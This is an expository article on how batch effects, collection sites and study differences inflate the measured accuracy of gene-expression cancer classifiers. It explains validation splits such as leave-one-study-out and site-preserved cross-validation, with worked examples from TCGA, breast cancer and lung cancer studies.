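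The researchers processed 2,241 blood samples from patients with six cancers. To limit differences in ancestry, their main comparison used the 1,522 patients whom TCGA records as white. The number of variants per patient varied with the sequencing centre. Counts were similar across patients with skin, stomach and thyroid cancer, whose samples were sequenced at the Broad Institute. Counts were up to 30% higher in patients with breast and uterine cancer, whose samples were sequenced at Washington University, and in patients with liver cancer, whose samples were sequenced at Baylor College of Medicine.

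Samples of each cancer type went to a single centre, so the liver cancer result alone could have reflected either the centre or the disease. The centre is the likely cause because three unrelated cancers at the Broad Institute showed the same pattern. The pattern held with each of four variant-detection programs and in another group's catalogue covering all 33 cancer types.

Rasnic and colleagues compared where variants fell within 104 known cancer risk genes, and by their criterion only 35 were free of the batch effect. *BRCA1* was affected, but *BRCA2* was relatively insensitive. They didn't train a classifier, but one that predicted cancer type from these variants could do well by detecting which centre sequenced the sample. Holding out source sites would not expose this problem, because samples from patients with the same cancer were sequenced at the same centre whichever hospital they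 came from.

### Holding out whole sites in a 33-type classifier

Researchers usually test TCGA cancer-type classifiers on a random split of the data. Chowdhury and Kamal cite accuracies of 90% to 96%, and wanted to know how much of that accuracy depends on the collection site. They had 10,469 tumours of 33 types. They set aside 2,095 as a final test set and used the other 8,374 for cross-validation.

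Their classifier is a logistic regression on 1,000 genes. Choosing the genes takes four steps:

1. Keep genes that are active in at least 20 training samples.
2. Drop genes whose activity follows sample quality within a cancer type.
3. Keep the 3,000 genes that best separate the cancer types one at a time, with quotas for different kinds of gene.
4. Rank these with Boruta, a method built on random forests that looks for every gene with useful information.

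In the site-grouped version, all tumours with the same code stayed in the same fold. The researchers reran all four steps on each training set, so the held-out sites did not affect which genes the classifier used.

| | Random splits | Whole sites held out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced accuracy, all types | 0.947 | 0.920 |
| Colon cancer, share recognised | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Rectal cancer, share recognised | 0.68 | 0.33 |
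| Balanced accuracy without colon cancer, rectal cancer and leukaemia | 0.957 | 0.950 |

All the leukaemia samples came from one site, so holding out that site leaves no leukaemia to train on. With leukaemia excluded, balanced accuracy fell by 0.026. Chowdhury and Kamal attribute almost all of this fall to colon and rectal cancer, but by their own figures the share is closer to three-quarters. The losses for those two cancers, 0.27 and 0.35, contribute 0.019 when averaged over 32 cancer types. The other types, which each changed by less than 0.05, account for the rest.

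On new sites, the classifier was no better than guessing at telling colon from rectal tumours, which is worse than the table suggests. If a classifier recognised every colorectal tumour but guessed which of the two it was, the share of colon tumours it got right and the share of rectal tumours it got right would add up to 1, however often it guessed "colon". The two shares add up to 1.53 with random splits, but only 0.91 with whole sites held out.

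Colon and rectal tumours have nearly identical biology, which must partly explain why the classifier confused them. Chowdhury and Kamal cite TCGA's colorectal study, which found the two molecularly indistinguishable. An earlier neural network, in *Convolutional neural network models for cancer type prediction based on gene expression* (2019), also made many of its errors on this pair. But similar biology would make the two hard to separate under any split, so it can't explain why the classifier did so much better when it was trained on other tumours from the same collection sites.

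A site shortcut would explain that. Of the 37 codes involved, 24 had only colon tumours and 13 had only rectal ones, so a classifier that recognises the code can tell which type the tumour is. When the tumours themselves differ so little, even a faint batch signature could be the most useful signal available.

The classifier also lost training data when a code was held out. One code supplied 44% of the rectal tumours. Chowdhury and Kamal point out that a single code also supplied 90% of the adrenal cancers, yet the share recognised stayed at 0.951. Adrenal cancer is probably distinctive enough to learn from a few examples, though, so the two cases aren't closely comparable. The colon result is more informative, because a shortage of rectal examples should, if anything, lead the classifier to label more doubtful tumours "colon" and so recognise a larger share of colon cancers. That share instead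 fell by 0.27.

The site-grouped result may exaggerate the problem. If one hospital sent colon tumours under one code and rectal tumours under another, the codes could land in different folds. A classifier that had learned to associate the hospital with colon cancer would then misclassify the hospital's rectal tumours. That could push the result below chance, though 0.91 is close enough to 1 that noise, or a few tumours assigned to other organs, could also explain the shortfall. Grouping by institution instead of code would keep each hospital's tumours in the same fold.

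A site shortcut seems the best explanation for most of the colorectal fall, but its share is uncertain. It would help to remove the same number of rectal tumours from training at random, so that every site stays represented. If the classifier still recognised about 68% of rectal cancers, loss of data could not be the cause. Chowdhury and Kamal don't report this experiment.

For the other cancers, the small fall of 0.008 suggests that the classifier relies little on differences between collection sites within a cancer type. But holding out site codes doesn't test for reliance on technical features that a whole cancer type shares, such as a plate or a protocol, because these appear in both the training and test data. The kidney cancer that fitted on one plate, for example, has samples from that plate in every fold. Tumours from different organs differ so much that the classifier can probably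 tell them apart without such features, but this experiment can't show whether it uses them.

### Breast cancer subtypes in a Swedish cohort

Testing on data from outside TCGA removes this problem. Chowdhury and Kamal did so for a different task, predicting the five PAM50 subtypes of breast cancer. They trained on 797 TCGA tumours and tested on 3,273 from SCAN-B, a Swedish cohort intended to represent all breast cancer patients in its region. Logistic regression with 50 genes had a balanced accuracy of 0.855. A model using the 50 genes that define the subtypes, trained and tested in the same way, reached 0.876.

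So the classifier had learned something that holds in another country and another laboratory. Three features of the test made the transfer easier. The subtypes are defined by gene expression. The researchers rescaled each gene within each cohort, which removes any constant shift between TCGA and SCAN-B but requires a whole cohort of new patients rather than a single patient. SCAN-B lacked measurements for eight or nine of the top 50 genes, most of which don't code for proteins, so the researchers replaced them with the next genes on the list.

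The choice of classifier mattered more than the choice of genes. LightGBM, which like XGBoost combines many decision trees, reached only 0.789 with the selected genes and 0.809 with the subtype-defining ones. In TCGA cross-validation on the 33 cancer types, it had scored 0.941, close to logistic regression's 0.947. Similar scores within TCGA were therefore a poor guide to how the two methods would compare elsewhere, although the tasks were different.

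### When the site signal comes from the patients

A model that identifies the the collection site may be detecting differences between the hospitals' patients, such as how advanced their tumours are, rather than differences in laboratory processing. *Deep Learning-Based Prediction of Molecular Tumor Biomarkers from H&E* (2022), a review of models that read tumour images, notes that survival and gene-expression patterns differ significantly between TCGA sites. A model that predicts survival partly from site could therefore be using a processing artefact, a real difference in disease, or both.

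One of the *PCA-Plus* examples shows how a biological split could be mistaken for a technical one. Methylation profiles of kidney tumours formed two clear clusters on the PCA plot. The dispersion separability criterion (DSC) on that plot was 0.267 when the profiles were grouped by batch and 0.706 when they were grouped by the patient's sex. If one hospital had treated mostly men and another mostly women, a model could have used sex-related methylation differences to tell the hospitals apart, even if their samples had been processed identically.

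Tumour purity, the proportion of cancer cells in a sample, is harder to classify. It partly reflects the tumour, since some tumours grow mixed with more normal tissue than others, but it may also reflect where the surgeon or pathologist cut. Molania and colleagues found that purity varies substantially within TCGA and that standard normalization doesn't remove this variation. Whether to remove it depends on the research question. Purity is a nuisance in a study of what cancer cells do, but it can also help predict how a patient will fare.

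Researchers can look for these explanations by adding clinical columns to the table of site against label. *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (2024) does this for five sites that contributed lung tumours, listing diagnosis, stage and the tumour's location in the lung. Researchers can then try to predict the site from age, sex, stage and purity alone. If these predict it as well as the molecular profile does, patient differences could account for the signal. If the profile still predicts the site much better among patients of the same stage and sex, processing becomes a more likely explanation, although unrecorded differences such as diet or earlier treatment remain possible.

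Measuring the same tumours again in a different laboratory would give a clearer answer, as repeat measurement did for the microRNA arrays at Memorial Sloan Kettering. It would still miss errors caused by what happened to the tissue between surgery and freezing, because these affect both measurements.

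## Choosing a validation split

Chowdhury and Kamal's classifier recognised 68% of rectal cancers with random splits and 33% with whole sites held out. Both figures are accurate, but the 68% applies to other patients from the same sites and the 33% to patients from new sites. A good split makes the test samples differ from the training samples in the same ways that future patients' samples will.

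### Six ways to split the data

| Split | How it works | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Chance decides which fold each sample joins | How well will the classifier do on more samples from the same sites and processing runs? |
| Grouped by processing run | All samples from a plate or run stay in one fold | Will it work on the laboratory's next run? |
| Grouped by site | All samples from a hospital stay in one fold | Will it work at a new hospital that follows the same protocol? |
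| Ordered by date | Training uses earlier samples and testing uses later ones | Will it still work next year? |
| Leave-one-study-out | Each study in turn serves as the test set | Will a classifier built this way work in a study with its own patients and methods? |
| Fresh external cohort | Researchers finish the classifier, then test it on samples that played no part in its development | Does this particular classifier work somewhere new? |

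A split lower in the table isn't always stricter. Holding out a hospital can leave training samples that were processed on the same plates as the test samples, as in TCGA. Researchers can drop those samples too, but this shrinks the training set. Splitting by date exposes gradual changes such as instrument drift, but it allows fewer repeats than the other splits. Researchers can get several estimates by moving the cutoff, for example by training on samples through 2022 and testing on 2023, then training through 2023 and testing on 2024.

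Leave-one-study-out validation (called leave-one-dataset-out in microbiome papers) tests the training procedure, because it trains a new classifier for every held-out study. An external cohort tests the finished classifier, including its threshold, and can expose a quirk that all the original studies share. However, a single cohort may be unusually easy or hard to classify. *Blood-based identification of non-responders to anti-TNF therapy in rheumatoid arthritis* gives this as a reason for rotating through four datasets instead of choosing one as the test set. An external cohort also stops being an independent test once researchers use its results to revise the classifier.

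In *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) measured how much the choice of split matters, using 103,438 electrocardiograms from five sources. For each of four kinds of model, they held out each source in turn as the "new hospital", estimated the AUC by cross-validation on the other four, and compared the estimate with the AUC on the held-out source. Random folds overestimated the AUC by 0.04 to 0.11 on average, depending on the model. When each fold was a whole source, the average error was between −0.03 and 0.004. The whole-source estimates usually varied more from one test source to the next, but their overall error was smaller for every model.

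### When a random split is the right choice

Leinonen and colleagues consider random folds suitable when several hospitals build a classifier for their own use. Holding out each hospital would test the classifier on a hospital missing from its training data, which will never happen in use, and could lead the hospitals to reject a useful tool. Even a site signal can improve predictions in this setting, as it did for the pneumonia model at the hospitals where it was trained.

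This argument assumes that site and label will have the same relation in future patients as in the training data. In many datasets that relation came from recruitment and won't persist. If the hospitals in the two-hospital table later test everyone who has symptoms, the 90/10 imbalance will disappear, so a random split would overstate the accuracy even for the same hospitals. A simple safeguard is to keep the random split but calculate the AUC separately within each hospital, so that recognising the hospital doesn't help.

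The hospitals' future samples will also come from new plates and reagent lots. A classifier for local use should therefore still be tested on samples from new processing runs or later dates.

### Leave-one-study-out validation, step by step

Everything the classifier learns has to come from the training studies, including how to normalise the data and which genes to use. With five studies, the procedure is:

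1. Set one study aside.
2. Estimate the normalisation, and any batch correction, from the other four, and save the reference values.
3. Select features using only the four training studies.
4. Tune the settings with an inner loop that leaves out each of the four in turn, repeating steps 2 and 3 on the remaining three.
5. Train on all four studies with the best settings, and fix the threshold.
6. Adjust the held-out study to the saved reference values, score its samples and calculate the AUC.
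7. Repeat for the other studies, and report all five results as well as their average.
8. Build the final classifier by applying steps 2 to 5 to all five studies.

With ten candidate settings, the inner loop trains 40 classifiers for each held-out study, so steps 1 to 7 train 205 in total. That is usually manageable for a table of a few hundred samples, but Leinonen and colleagues warn that the procedure requires considerable computation.

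Skipping step 2 can inflate the performance estimate. In an early analysis for *Cohort Effects, Not Treatment Response, Dominate Public Immunotherapy Cohorts* (2026), the researchers applied batch correction to all the data before cross-validation, and a random forest reached an AUC of 0.995. They recognised the leakage and discarded the result.

The inner loop in step 4 should also leave out whole studies. *A generalizable 29-mRNA neural-network classifier for acute bacterial and viral infections* compared this with random inner folds, using 18 studies divided into three outer folds. Classifiers that performed well in random inner folds did substantially worse on the outer studies. When the inner folds left out whole studies, this drop was much smaller, and in most cases the chosen classifiers also performed better on the outer studies. A likely reason is that random inner folds favour settings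 that let the classifier use batch signatures.

For step 6, many researchers instead rescale each gene within the held-out study, as Chowdhury and Kamal did with the Swedish cohort. This doesn't use the labels, but it makes each patient's score depend on the other patients in the study. Weng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Patient overlap, cohort-relative scaling, and biological context in cross-cohort evaluation*, examined a 15-gene score that subtracts the cohort's average from each gene and divides by the standard deviation, so the same tumour can get a different score in a cohort with a different mix of patients. As an alternative, they ranked the 15 genes among 12,151 genes within each sample, which requires no data from other patients.

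### Balancing folds made of whole sites

Leaving out one site at a time is impractical when there are dozens of sites and many have only a few cases. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) put several whole sites in each fold and choose the grouping that best balances the outcomes across folds. They call this preserved-site cross-validation.

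They developed it for TCGA's microscope images after finding that a neural network could identify the source site from the images, with an average AUC between 0.964 and 0.998 depending on the cancer. A network that used clinical characteristics instead averaged only 0.623, so recorded differences between patients explain little of the signal.

To choose the folds, let *m*(*s*, *c*) be 1 if site *s* is in fold *c* and 0 otherwise, and let *n*(*s*, *f*) be the number of patients at site *s* with outcome *f*. With *k* folds, the method minimises

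Σ over *c* and *f* of [ Σₛ *m*(*s*, *c*) *n*(*s*, *f*) − (1/*k*) Σₛ *n*(*s*, *f*) ]²

subject to each site being in exactly one fold. The expression in brackets is the number of patients with a given outcome in a fold, minus an equal share of all such patients. Because the quantity to minimise is a sum of squares, this is a quadratic programming problem, which standard software can solve.

Here is an invented example with five sites and three folds:

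| Site | Cases | Controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 25 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 25 |
| C | 20 | 10 |
| D | 10 | 20 |
| E | 30 | 30 |

Pairing A with B and C with D, and leaving E alone, gives three folds with 30 cases and 30 controls each, so the sum is 0. Pairing A with C and B with D also gives three folds of 60 patients, but one has 45 cases and another has 15, so the sum is 4 × 15² = 900.

Howard and colleagues compared ordinary and site-preserved folds for 58 features across six cancers, including mutations, tumour grade, ancestry and survival. The AUC was 0.069 lower on average with site-preserved folds, and individual changes ranged from a gain of 0.042 to a loss of 0.291. Of the 56 features that the networks could predict with ordinary folds, 51 had a lower AUC with site-preserved folds, and for 20 the networks no longer did significantly better than chance.

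The pattern fits a site shortcut. Genetic ancestry varies greatly between hospitals, and its AUC in breast cancer fell from 0.798 to 0.507 with site-preserved folds. Predictions of oestrogen-receptor status and of the tumour's microscopic type barely changed. Loss of training data can't explain much of this, because both versions used three folds and in 32 of the 58 comparisons the site-preserved folds were as well balanced as the ordinary ones. But some of the affected mutations were rare, so chance could explain part of the individual changes.

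Howard and colleagues recommend never training and testing on the same site when an outcome varies between sites. Their method, keeping each site's patients within one fold, works less well when one site dominates. For seven features, all in colorectal cancer, at least one fold was more than ten patients away from perfect balance. One organisation had supplied most of the tumours with a known result for microsatellite instability (a defect in DNA repair), so a single fold held more than three-quarters of them. The method can also hide a real biological association that exists at only one site.

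### One-class studies and pooled predictions

A study with only cases has no AUC, because it has no controls. Researchers can still report the classifier's sensitivity in that study, using a threshold fixed on the training studies. Putting the study in a fold with a control-only study would produce an AUC, but every case would come from one study and every control from the other, so any batch difference could look like disease signal.

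Pooling the predictions from all the held-out studies to calculate one AUC causes similar trouble. Suppose one study has 80 cases and 20 controls, and a second has 20 cases and 80 controls. A classifier that has learned nothing gives every sample the share of cases in its training data. When trained on the second study, it gives every sample in the first a score of 0.2, and when trained on the first, it gives every sample in the second a score of 0.8.

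Every sample within a study has the same score, so each study's AUC is 0.5. Pooling the studies creates 10,000 case-control pairs. In 6,400 of them, a case from the case-rich study scores 0.2 and a control from the other study scores 0.8, which is the wrong order. Another 400 pairs are in the right order, and the remaining 3,200 are ties, which count as half. The pooled AUC is (400 + 1,600)/10,000 = 0.20.

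Pooling can also inflate the AUC. If a measurement difference put all the scores in the study with more cases above those in the other study, the pooled AUC would be 0.80, even if the classifier were guessing within each study. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) found in simulations that combining two datasets inflated the AUC if the dataset with more cancers had higher scores, and deflated it if that dataset had lower scores.

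Pooling predictions across folds can cause errors even when the folds are random and the share of cases varies only slightly. *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies* (Parker, Günter and Bedo, 2007) found pooled AUCs below 0.3 in ten-fold cross-validation on random data. In *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024), logistic regression on random data had an average AUC of 0.23 when one sample was held out at a time. The remedy proposed there is to also remove a training sample of the class opposite to the held-out one, which keeps the share of cases in the training set constant. This raised the AUC by 0.005 to 0.021 in four published analyses. The bias also affected tuning, because it penalised simpler models most.

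Rebalancing the training data wouldn't remove measurement differences between the held-out studies. Averaging the per-study AUCs avoids both problems, and Parker and colleagues recommend averaging over folds for the same reason. However, small test sets give unstable AUCs, as *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) notes. A plain average also gives a study of 30 patients as much influence as one of 500. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) calls for researchers to state their weighting. Equal weights suit a question about the typical study, while weighting by study size gives a result closer to the typical patient's experience.

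### Comparing training sets of equal size

Holding out a large study removes a lot of training data, so performance could fall even if the classifier hasn't learned a batch signature. Suppose one study supplied 300 of 700 samples. Holding it out leaves 400 for training, while five-fold random cross-validation trains on 560.

A fairer comparison draws 400 training samples at random from all 700, with the same number of cases as before. The classifier then predicts the samples from the large study that are not in the training set, about 129 on average. The AUC, averaged over many draws, can be compared with the leave-one-study-out AUC. The training set size and the test population match, so the remaining difference reflects whether the classifier saw that study during training.

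Few researchers seem to go this far. *Measuring the Effect of Inter-Study Variability on Estimating Prediction Error* used a stratified training loop to reduce the bias from unequal sample numbers. Leinonen and colleagues had four training sources, so they used four random folds, which gives similar training sizes only on average.

Matching the sizes makes the comparison fair, but the leave-one-study-out estimate is still somewhat pessimistic because the final classifier will learn from every study, including the one missing from each test. The arthritis researchers had 116 patients in total but trained on only 72 to 101 at a time, and they regard their estimate as too low for this reason. With only two or three hospitals, leaving one out also removes much of the variety in the training data.

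### The same patients in two datasets

Splitting by study doesn't fully separate the training and test data if the studies share patients. Researchers often reuse specimens, and public databases give each dataset its own accession number whether or not the patients are new. A classifier can then do well on a held-out study partly because it trained on some of the same people.

*The Doppelgänger Effect* (Waldron, Riester et al., 2016) searched thousands of gene-expression profiles from ovarian, breast, bladder and colorectal cancers. It found probable duplicates in more than half of the studies, including some from different continents and some published years apart. *DupChecker* (Sheng, Shyr and Chen, 2014) examined three public colon cancer datasets with 608 samples. About three-quarters of the data files had an exact copy in one of the other datasets. Two datasets came from the same Australian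 laboratory and the third from a US institute.

Weng and colleagues found that 58 of the 68 patients with triple-negative breast cancer in one public dataset (GSE20194) were also in another (GSE25055), so they excluded GSE20194. Counting the 57 confirmed duplicates as another cohort would have raised the apparent number of patients from 285 to 342. Two of their four remaining cohorts came from the same parent study. Holding out such cohorts together would be safer in leave-one-study-out validation.

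There are several ways to look for duplicates:

- **Patient identifiers.** These give the clearest match, but different datasets may use different names for the same person.
- **File fingerprints.** DupChecker computes a short code from each raw data file and looks for identical codes. It took less than a minute to process the 608 colon cancer files, but it can't detect a specimen that a laboratory measured twice.
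- **Similar profiles.** Bioconductor's *doppelgangR*, the software from Waldron and colleagues, flags pairs of samples whose gene expression is more alike than expected. It can also compare clinical data and identifiers.

Batch effects can hide duplicates by making two measurements of the same tumour look different. In Bioconductor's *doppelgangR vignette*, a search of two Japanese ovarian cancer datasets finds 43 candidate pairs after ComBat correction but only 4 without it. Correcting all the data together is harmless if the corrected values are used only to find duplicates. The default settings often miss some duplicates, so Bioconductor suggests inspecting the plots and adjusting the sensitivity. The method also relies on tumours differing more between patients than between repeat measurements, so it may work less well for tissues that vary less between people.

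### How much five studies can show

Suppose five held-out studies give AUCs of 0.90, 0.85, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.75. Their mean is 0.78 and their standard deviation is 0.115. For five values, the multiplier for a 95% interval (from the *t* distribution) is 2.78. The interval for the mean is therefore

0.78 ± 2.78 × 0.115/√5, or 0.64 to 0.92.

This interval describes the average over many similar studies. A hospital that wants to use the classifier needs to know how it may do in one more study, which brings in that study's own variation:

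0.78 ± 2.78 × 0.115 × √(1 + 1/5), or 0.43 to 1.13.

An AUC can't exceed 1, so the interval runs from 0.43 to 1. The classifier does well on average, but these data can't rule out that it would be useless at the next hospital.

Adding studies would narrow the interval for the mean AUC much more than the interval for a new study's AUC. With 20 studies and the same mean and standard deviation, the interval for the mean would shrink to 0.73 to 0.83, but the interval for a new study would still start at 0.53. Both calculations assume that the AUCs are independent and normally distributed, which is only roughly true because AUCs have an upper limit and the five classifiers share most of their training data.

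Part of the spread may also be due to chance within each study. An AUC of 0.78 from 20 cases and 20 controls has a standard error of about 0.07, compared with 0.02 for 200 of each. If the five studies were small, their true AUCs could be closer together than the measured ones, but if they were large, the 0.60 would need an explanation other than chance.

The arthritis classifier shows how wide these intervals can be. Its AUCs on four held-out datasets, each with roughly 15 to 44 test patients, were 0.82, 0.90, 0.57 and 0.57. The researchers report a mean of 0.71 and consider it generally consistent with their ten-fold cross-validation. By the same calculation as above, the 95% interval for that mean runs from 0.44 to 0.99, which includes chance (0.5).

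## How gene-expression predictors fare in studies they were not trained on

Four small arthritis datasets give only a weak estimate of how much worse predictors perform in new studies. Estimates are better for breast, lung and ovarian cancer, because many groups have published comparable gene-expression data on them. Predictors usually perform worse in studies they were not trained on, but the size of the drop varies widely, and a batch signature is only one possible cause.

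### Eight breast cancer studies, each tested on the others

Bernau, Riester and colleagues (2014), in *Cross-study validation for the assessment of prediction algorithms*, used eight public datasets of oestrogen-receptor-positive breast cancer to predict how long each patient would live without the cancer spreading to distant organs. They trained a predictor on one dataset, tested it on each of the other seven, and repeated this with every dataset as the training set. Leave-one-study-out validation instead trains on all the datasets but one and tests on the one left out.

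The fullest account is in Bernau's 2014 doctoral thesis, *Wrapper Algorithms and their Performance Assessment on High-dimensional Molecular Data*. The datasets had 57 to 507 eligible patients each, and all came from one manufacturer's microarrays. Bernau reports performance as a C-index, the AUC's counterpart for survival times. It is the probability that, of two patients, the one with the higher risk score relapses first. As with the AUC, 0.5 is chance.

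For each algorithm, the results form a matrix with a row for each training study and a column for each test study. The diagonal holds ordinary cross-validation within a study. Here is an invented matrix for three studies:

| | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on A | 0.70 (cross-validation) | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Trained on B | 0.66 | 0.69 (cross-validation) | 0.49 |
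| Trained on C | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.66 (cross-validation) |

Predictors average 0.68 in cross-validation within a single study (the diagonal) and 0.55 when tested on a different study (the other cells). Most of that gap comes from study C. Predictors trained on C perform acceptably in cross-validation within C but don't transfer to the other studies, and predictors trained on the other studies don't transfer to C. Without C, the averages are 0.70 and 0.65.

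Two of the eight real datasets, one from California and one from Memorial Sloan Kettering, behaved like study C. The C-index was about 0.5 whether the researchers used them for training or testing. They were the two smallest datasets (75 and 57 patients), and Bernau suggests that larger tumours or more patients with affected lymph nodes may also have set them apart. Differences in drug treatment between the studies had no obvious effect.

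With those two left out, cross-validation still gave C-indices about 0.06 higher than testing across studies. Bernau shows that this gap is larger than it sounds by translating it into a difference in risk. Suppose half the patients are at high risk and half at low risk, and a predictor identifies the two groups perfectly. If high-risk patients relapse at 2.7 times the rate of the others, the high-risk patient relapses first in 73% of mixed pairs, those with one patient from each group. Half of all pairs are mixed and the rest are ties, which count as half, so the C-index is 0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.62. Doubling the ratio to 5.4 raises the C-index by only about 0.06.

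Smaller training sets can't explain this gap, because predictors tested across studies trained on every patient in their training study, whereas four-fold cross-validation trains on only three-quarters of them. Each predictor trained on a single dataset, so it can't have learned to tell the eight datasets apart. It could still have learned a shortcut from batches within its dataset, and two of the eight datasets combined several collections.

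Outliers are harder to spot by eye when there are dozens of studies. Trippa, Waldron and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian nonparametric cross-study validation of prediction methods*, propose a model that sorts studies into clusters using only the matrix. If *Z*(*s*, *v*) is the performance of a predictor trained on study *s* and tested on study *v*, the model is

*Z*(*s*, *v*) = μ(*C*(*s*), *C*(*v*)) + ε(*s*, *v*)

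where *C*(*s*) is the cluster of study *s*, μ is the expected performance for that pair of clusters, and ε is chance error. Resampling the patients in each study gives an estimate of ε. Studies tend to land in the same cluster if their rows and columns are similar, allowing for that error, and the number of clusters doesn't have to be fixed in advance. Trippa and colleagues leave out the diagonal because batch effects may inflate it.

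They then compare algorithms within clusters of studies. If different genes predict survival in two parts of the world, it makes little sense to penalize an algorithm because a predictor it built from one region's data fails in the other. But the clusters don't show why the studies differ, since geography, measurement platform and faulty data could each produce the same pattern.

### A different winner

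Researchers also use cross-validation to choose between algorithms. This would still work if every algorithm's performance dropped by the same amount in new studies, so Bernau and colleagues compared how six algorithms ranked in cross-validation with how they ranked in new studies.

They simulated 1,000 collections of eight datasets so that the true ranking of the algorithms would be known. They drew 150 patients at a time from the real studies, kept their gene-expression profiles, and generated new survival times from a model fitted to each study. The "true" rank below is an algorithm's rank by average performance across studies over all the simulations. The other two columns give the median of its ranks within each collection.

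| Algorithm | How it weights genes | True rank | Testing across studies | Cross-validation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ridge | Keeps all genes, with small weights | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Plusminus | Gives genes equal weights, plus or minus | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| SuperPC | Combines outcome-related genes into a few components | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Unicox | Weights each gene by its own link to survival | 4 | 4 | 5 |
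| CoxBoost | Builds up weights in small steps | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Lasso | Drops most genes | 6 | 6 | 5 |

CoxBoost ranked two places higher in cross-validation than in validation across studies. Bernau suggests that such an algorithm is a "specialist", which adapts more closely to the study it is trained on.

In the real data, the agreement between the two rankings of the six algorithms depended on how the researchers summarised the matrix. With medians, Kendall's correlation was 0.6, meaning that the rankings ordered 12 of the 15 pairs of algorithms the same way. With upper quartiles, it was 0.07, or eight of the 15 pairs. This instability suggests that the algorithms performed similarly, and in the simulations their differences were indeed small compared with the gap between performance in cross-validation and in new studies. For someone choosing among these six, knowing how much they all drop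 in new studies would therefore be more useful than picking the best one.

### The drop shrinks as training studies are added

A predictor trained on one study cannot learn which patterns are peculiar to that study. *Measuring the Effect of Inter-Study Variability on Estimating Prediction Error* examines training on several studies, using 1,470 lung samples from 26 microarray studies that cover normal tissue and five diseases. It processes all the raw files in the same way and compares ten-fold random cross-validation with holding out one study at a time.

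They used two quite different classifiers, a support vector machine and ISSAC. ISSAC compares the activity of two genes within the same sample, for many such pairs. The drop in the table is the share of a class recognised with random splits minus the share recognised in held-out studies.

| Class | Studies | Samples | Drop, support vector machine | Drop, ISSAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal tissue | 17 | 469 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
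| Adenocarcinoma | 14 | 580 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 7 | 239 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Large cell carcinoma | 4 | 49 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 4 | 63 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Asthma | 3 | 70 | 0.76 | 0.69 |

Performance dropped most for classes with few studies, and the correlation between the number of studies and the drop was −0.93. But these classes also had few samples, and the asthma samples were collected differently. They came from brushing the airways or washing out part of the lung, whereas the cancer samples came from surgery. Asthma had three studies and two collection methods, so holding out one study may well remove the only asthma samples collected by its method. Random splits would hide this problem, and might even raise the score of a classifier that recognises the collection method.

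A second experiment avoided the differences between diseases by varying the number of studies within one class. With only two studies, the share of samples recognised was far lower in the held-out study than under a random split, for normal tissue and both common cancers. The gap narrowed as the researchers added studies, with each new study helping less than the one before. For adenocarcinoma, the gap was 0.26 with three microarray studies and 0.01 with all 14.

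More studies also meant more samples, which could explain part of that improvement. The researchers argue that variety helps even when the number of samples stays the same. They propose adding studies until the two figures meet, as a sign that the training data are diverse enough. That seems a sensible stopping rule for new studies that resemble the old ones, but it can't show how well a predictor would work at a hospital whose patients or methods differ from all 14.

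They repeated the comparison with four RNA-sequencing studies of adenocarcinoma and normal lung. After training on a single study, the classifier recognised 94% of adenocarcinomas in the others, against 96% with random splits, but only 56% of normal samples. The average of the two shares is 75%, so much of the high figure for cancer may come from a tendency to call unfamiliar samples cancer. Adding a second training study of normal tissue raised the share of normal samples recognised to 68%, still far short of the 98% with random splits.

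The 98% is itself suspect, because one of the four studies contributed only tumours and another only normal tissue. A classifier could therefore get many labels right by identifying which study a sample came from.

### Forecasting a trial of atezolizumab

In *The Future will be Different than Today*, Lu, Fridlyand and colleagues (2021) tested how well a held-out study represents a future one. They wanted to predict which lung cancer patients would respond to atezolizumab, a drug that helps the immune system attack tumours. They had gene expression and basic facts such as age and sex for 1,559 patients in four treatment groups from three earlier trials. A later trial, with 325 treated patients, served as the future study.

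The researchers split patients into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half, and measured how much more often the first half responded. These are the results for the lasso:

| | Difference in response rate |
| --- | --- |
| Forecast from random folds | 34 percentage points |
| Forecast from leaving out one treatment group at a time | 18 percentage points |
| Actual result in the later trial | 13 percentage points |

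The 13-point result has a standard error of up to about 5.5 points from chance alone, so it is compatible with the 18-point forecast but not the 34-point one. Leaving out whole groups also gave the closer forecast for the two other algorithms, a random forest and gradient boosting. The remaining optimism may have arisen because two of the four groups belonged to the same trial, so when one was the test set, the other was still in the training data.

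Some of the 34 points could come from identifying which trial a patient was in. Patients in two of the groups received atezolizumab alone, and those in the other two also received chemotherapy. If the combination produced more responses, a predictor that identified only the trial would do well in random folds without using any information specific to an individual tumour. Lu and colleagues don't give the difference within each group, which would have tested this. This is a real risk in the field, because the 2026 analysis of public immunotherapy cohorts concluded that cohort effects, not treatment response, dominate those data.

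### What causes the drop

A drop in performance in a new study does not prove that a predictor relied on batch. Lu and colleagues show this with a simulation in which patients' outcomes depend on a hidden biological factor. Only 15 of the 30 candidate measurements in each trial reflect the factor, and which 15 varies from trial to trial. The factor has the same distribution in every trial, so recognising the trial does not help predict the outcome. Cross-validation with random folds still overestimated performance in new trials, and the overestimate grew as the trials shared fewer informative measurements.

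Zhang, Bernau and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of different sources of heterogeneity on loss of accuracy*, tried to find out which differences between studies matter most. They simulated collections of microarray, RNA-sequencing and gut microbiome studies by resampling real ones, then changed one kind of difference at a time:

- **Patients.** They evened out known clinical characteristics across the studies.
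- **Expression.** They reduced differences in how genes vary together, which can arise from batch, platform or tumour purity.
- **The relation of genes to outcome.** They generated the outcomes in every study from the same model.

Making the patients or the expression patterns more alike across studies hardly narrowed the gap between cross-validation and testing across studies. Using the same model in every study narrowed it greatly. These results held for several diseases and for all three kinds of data.

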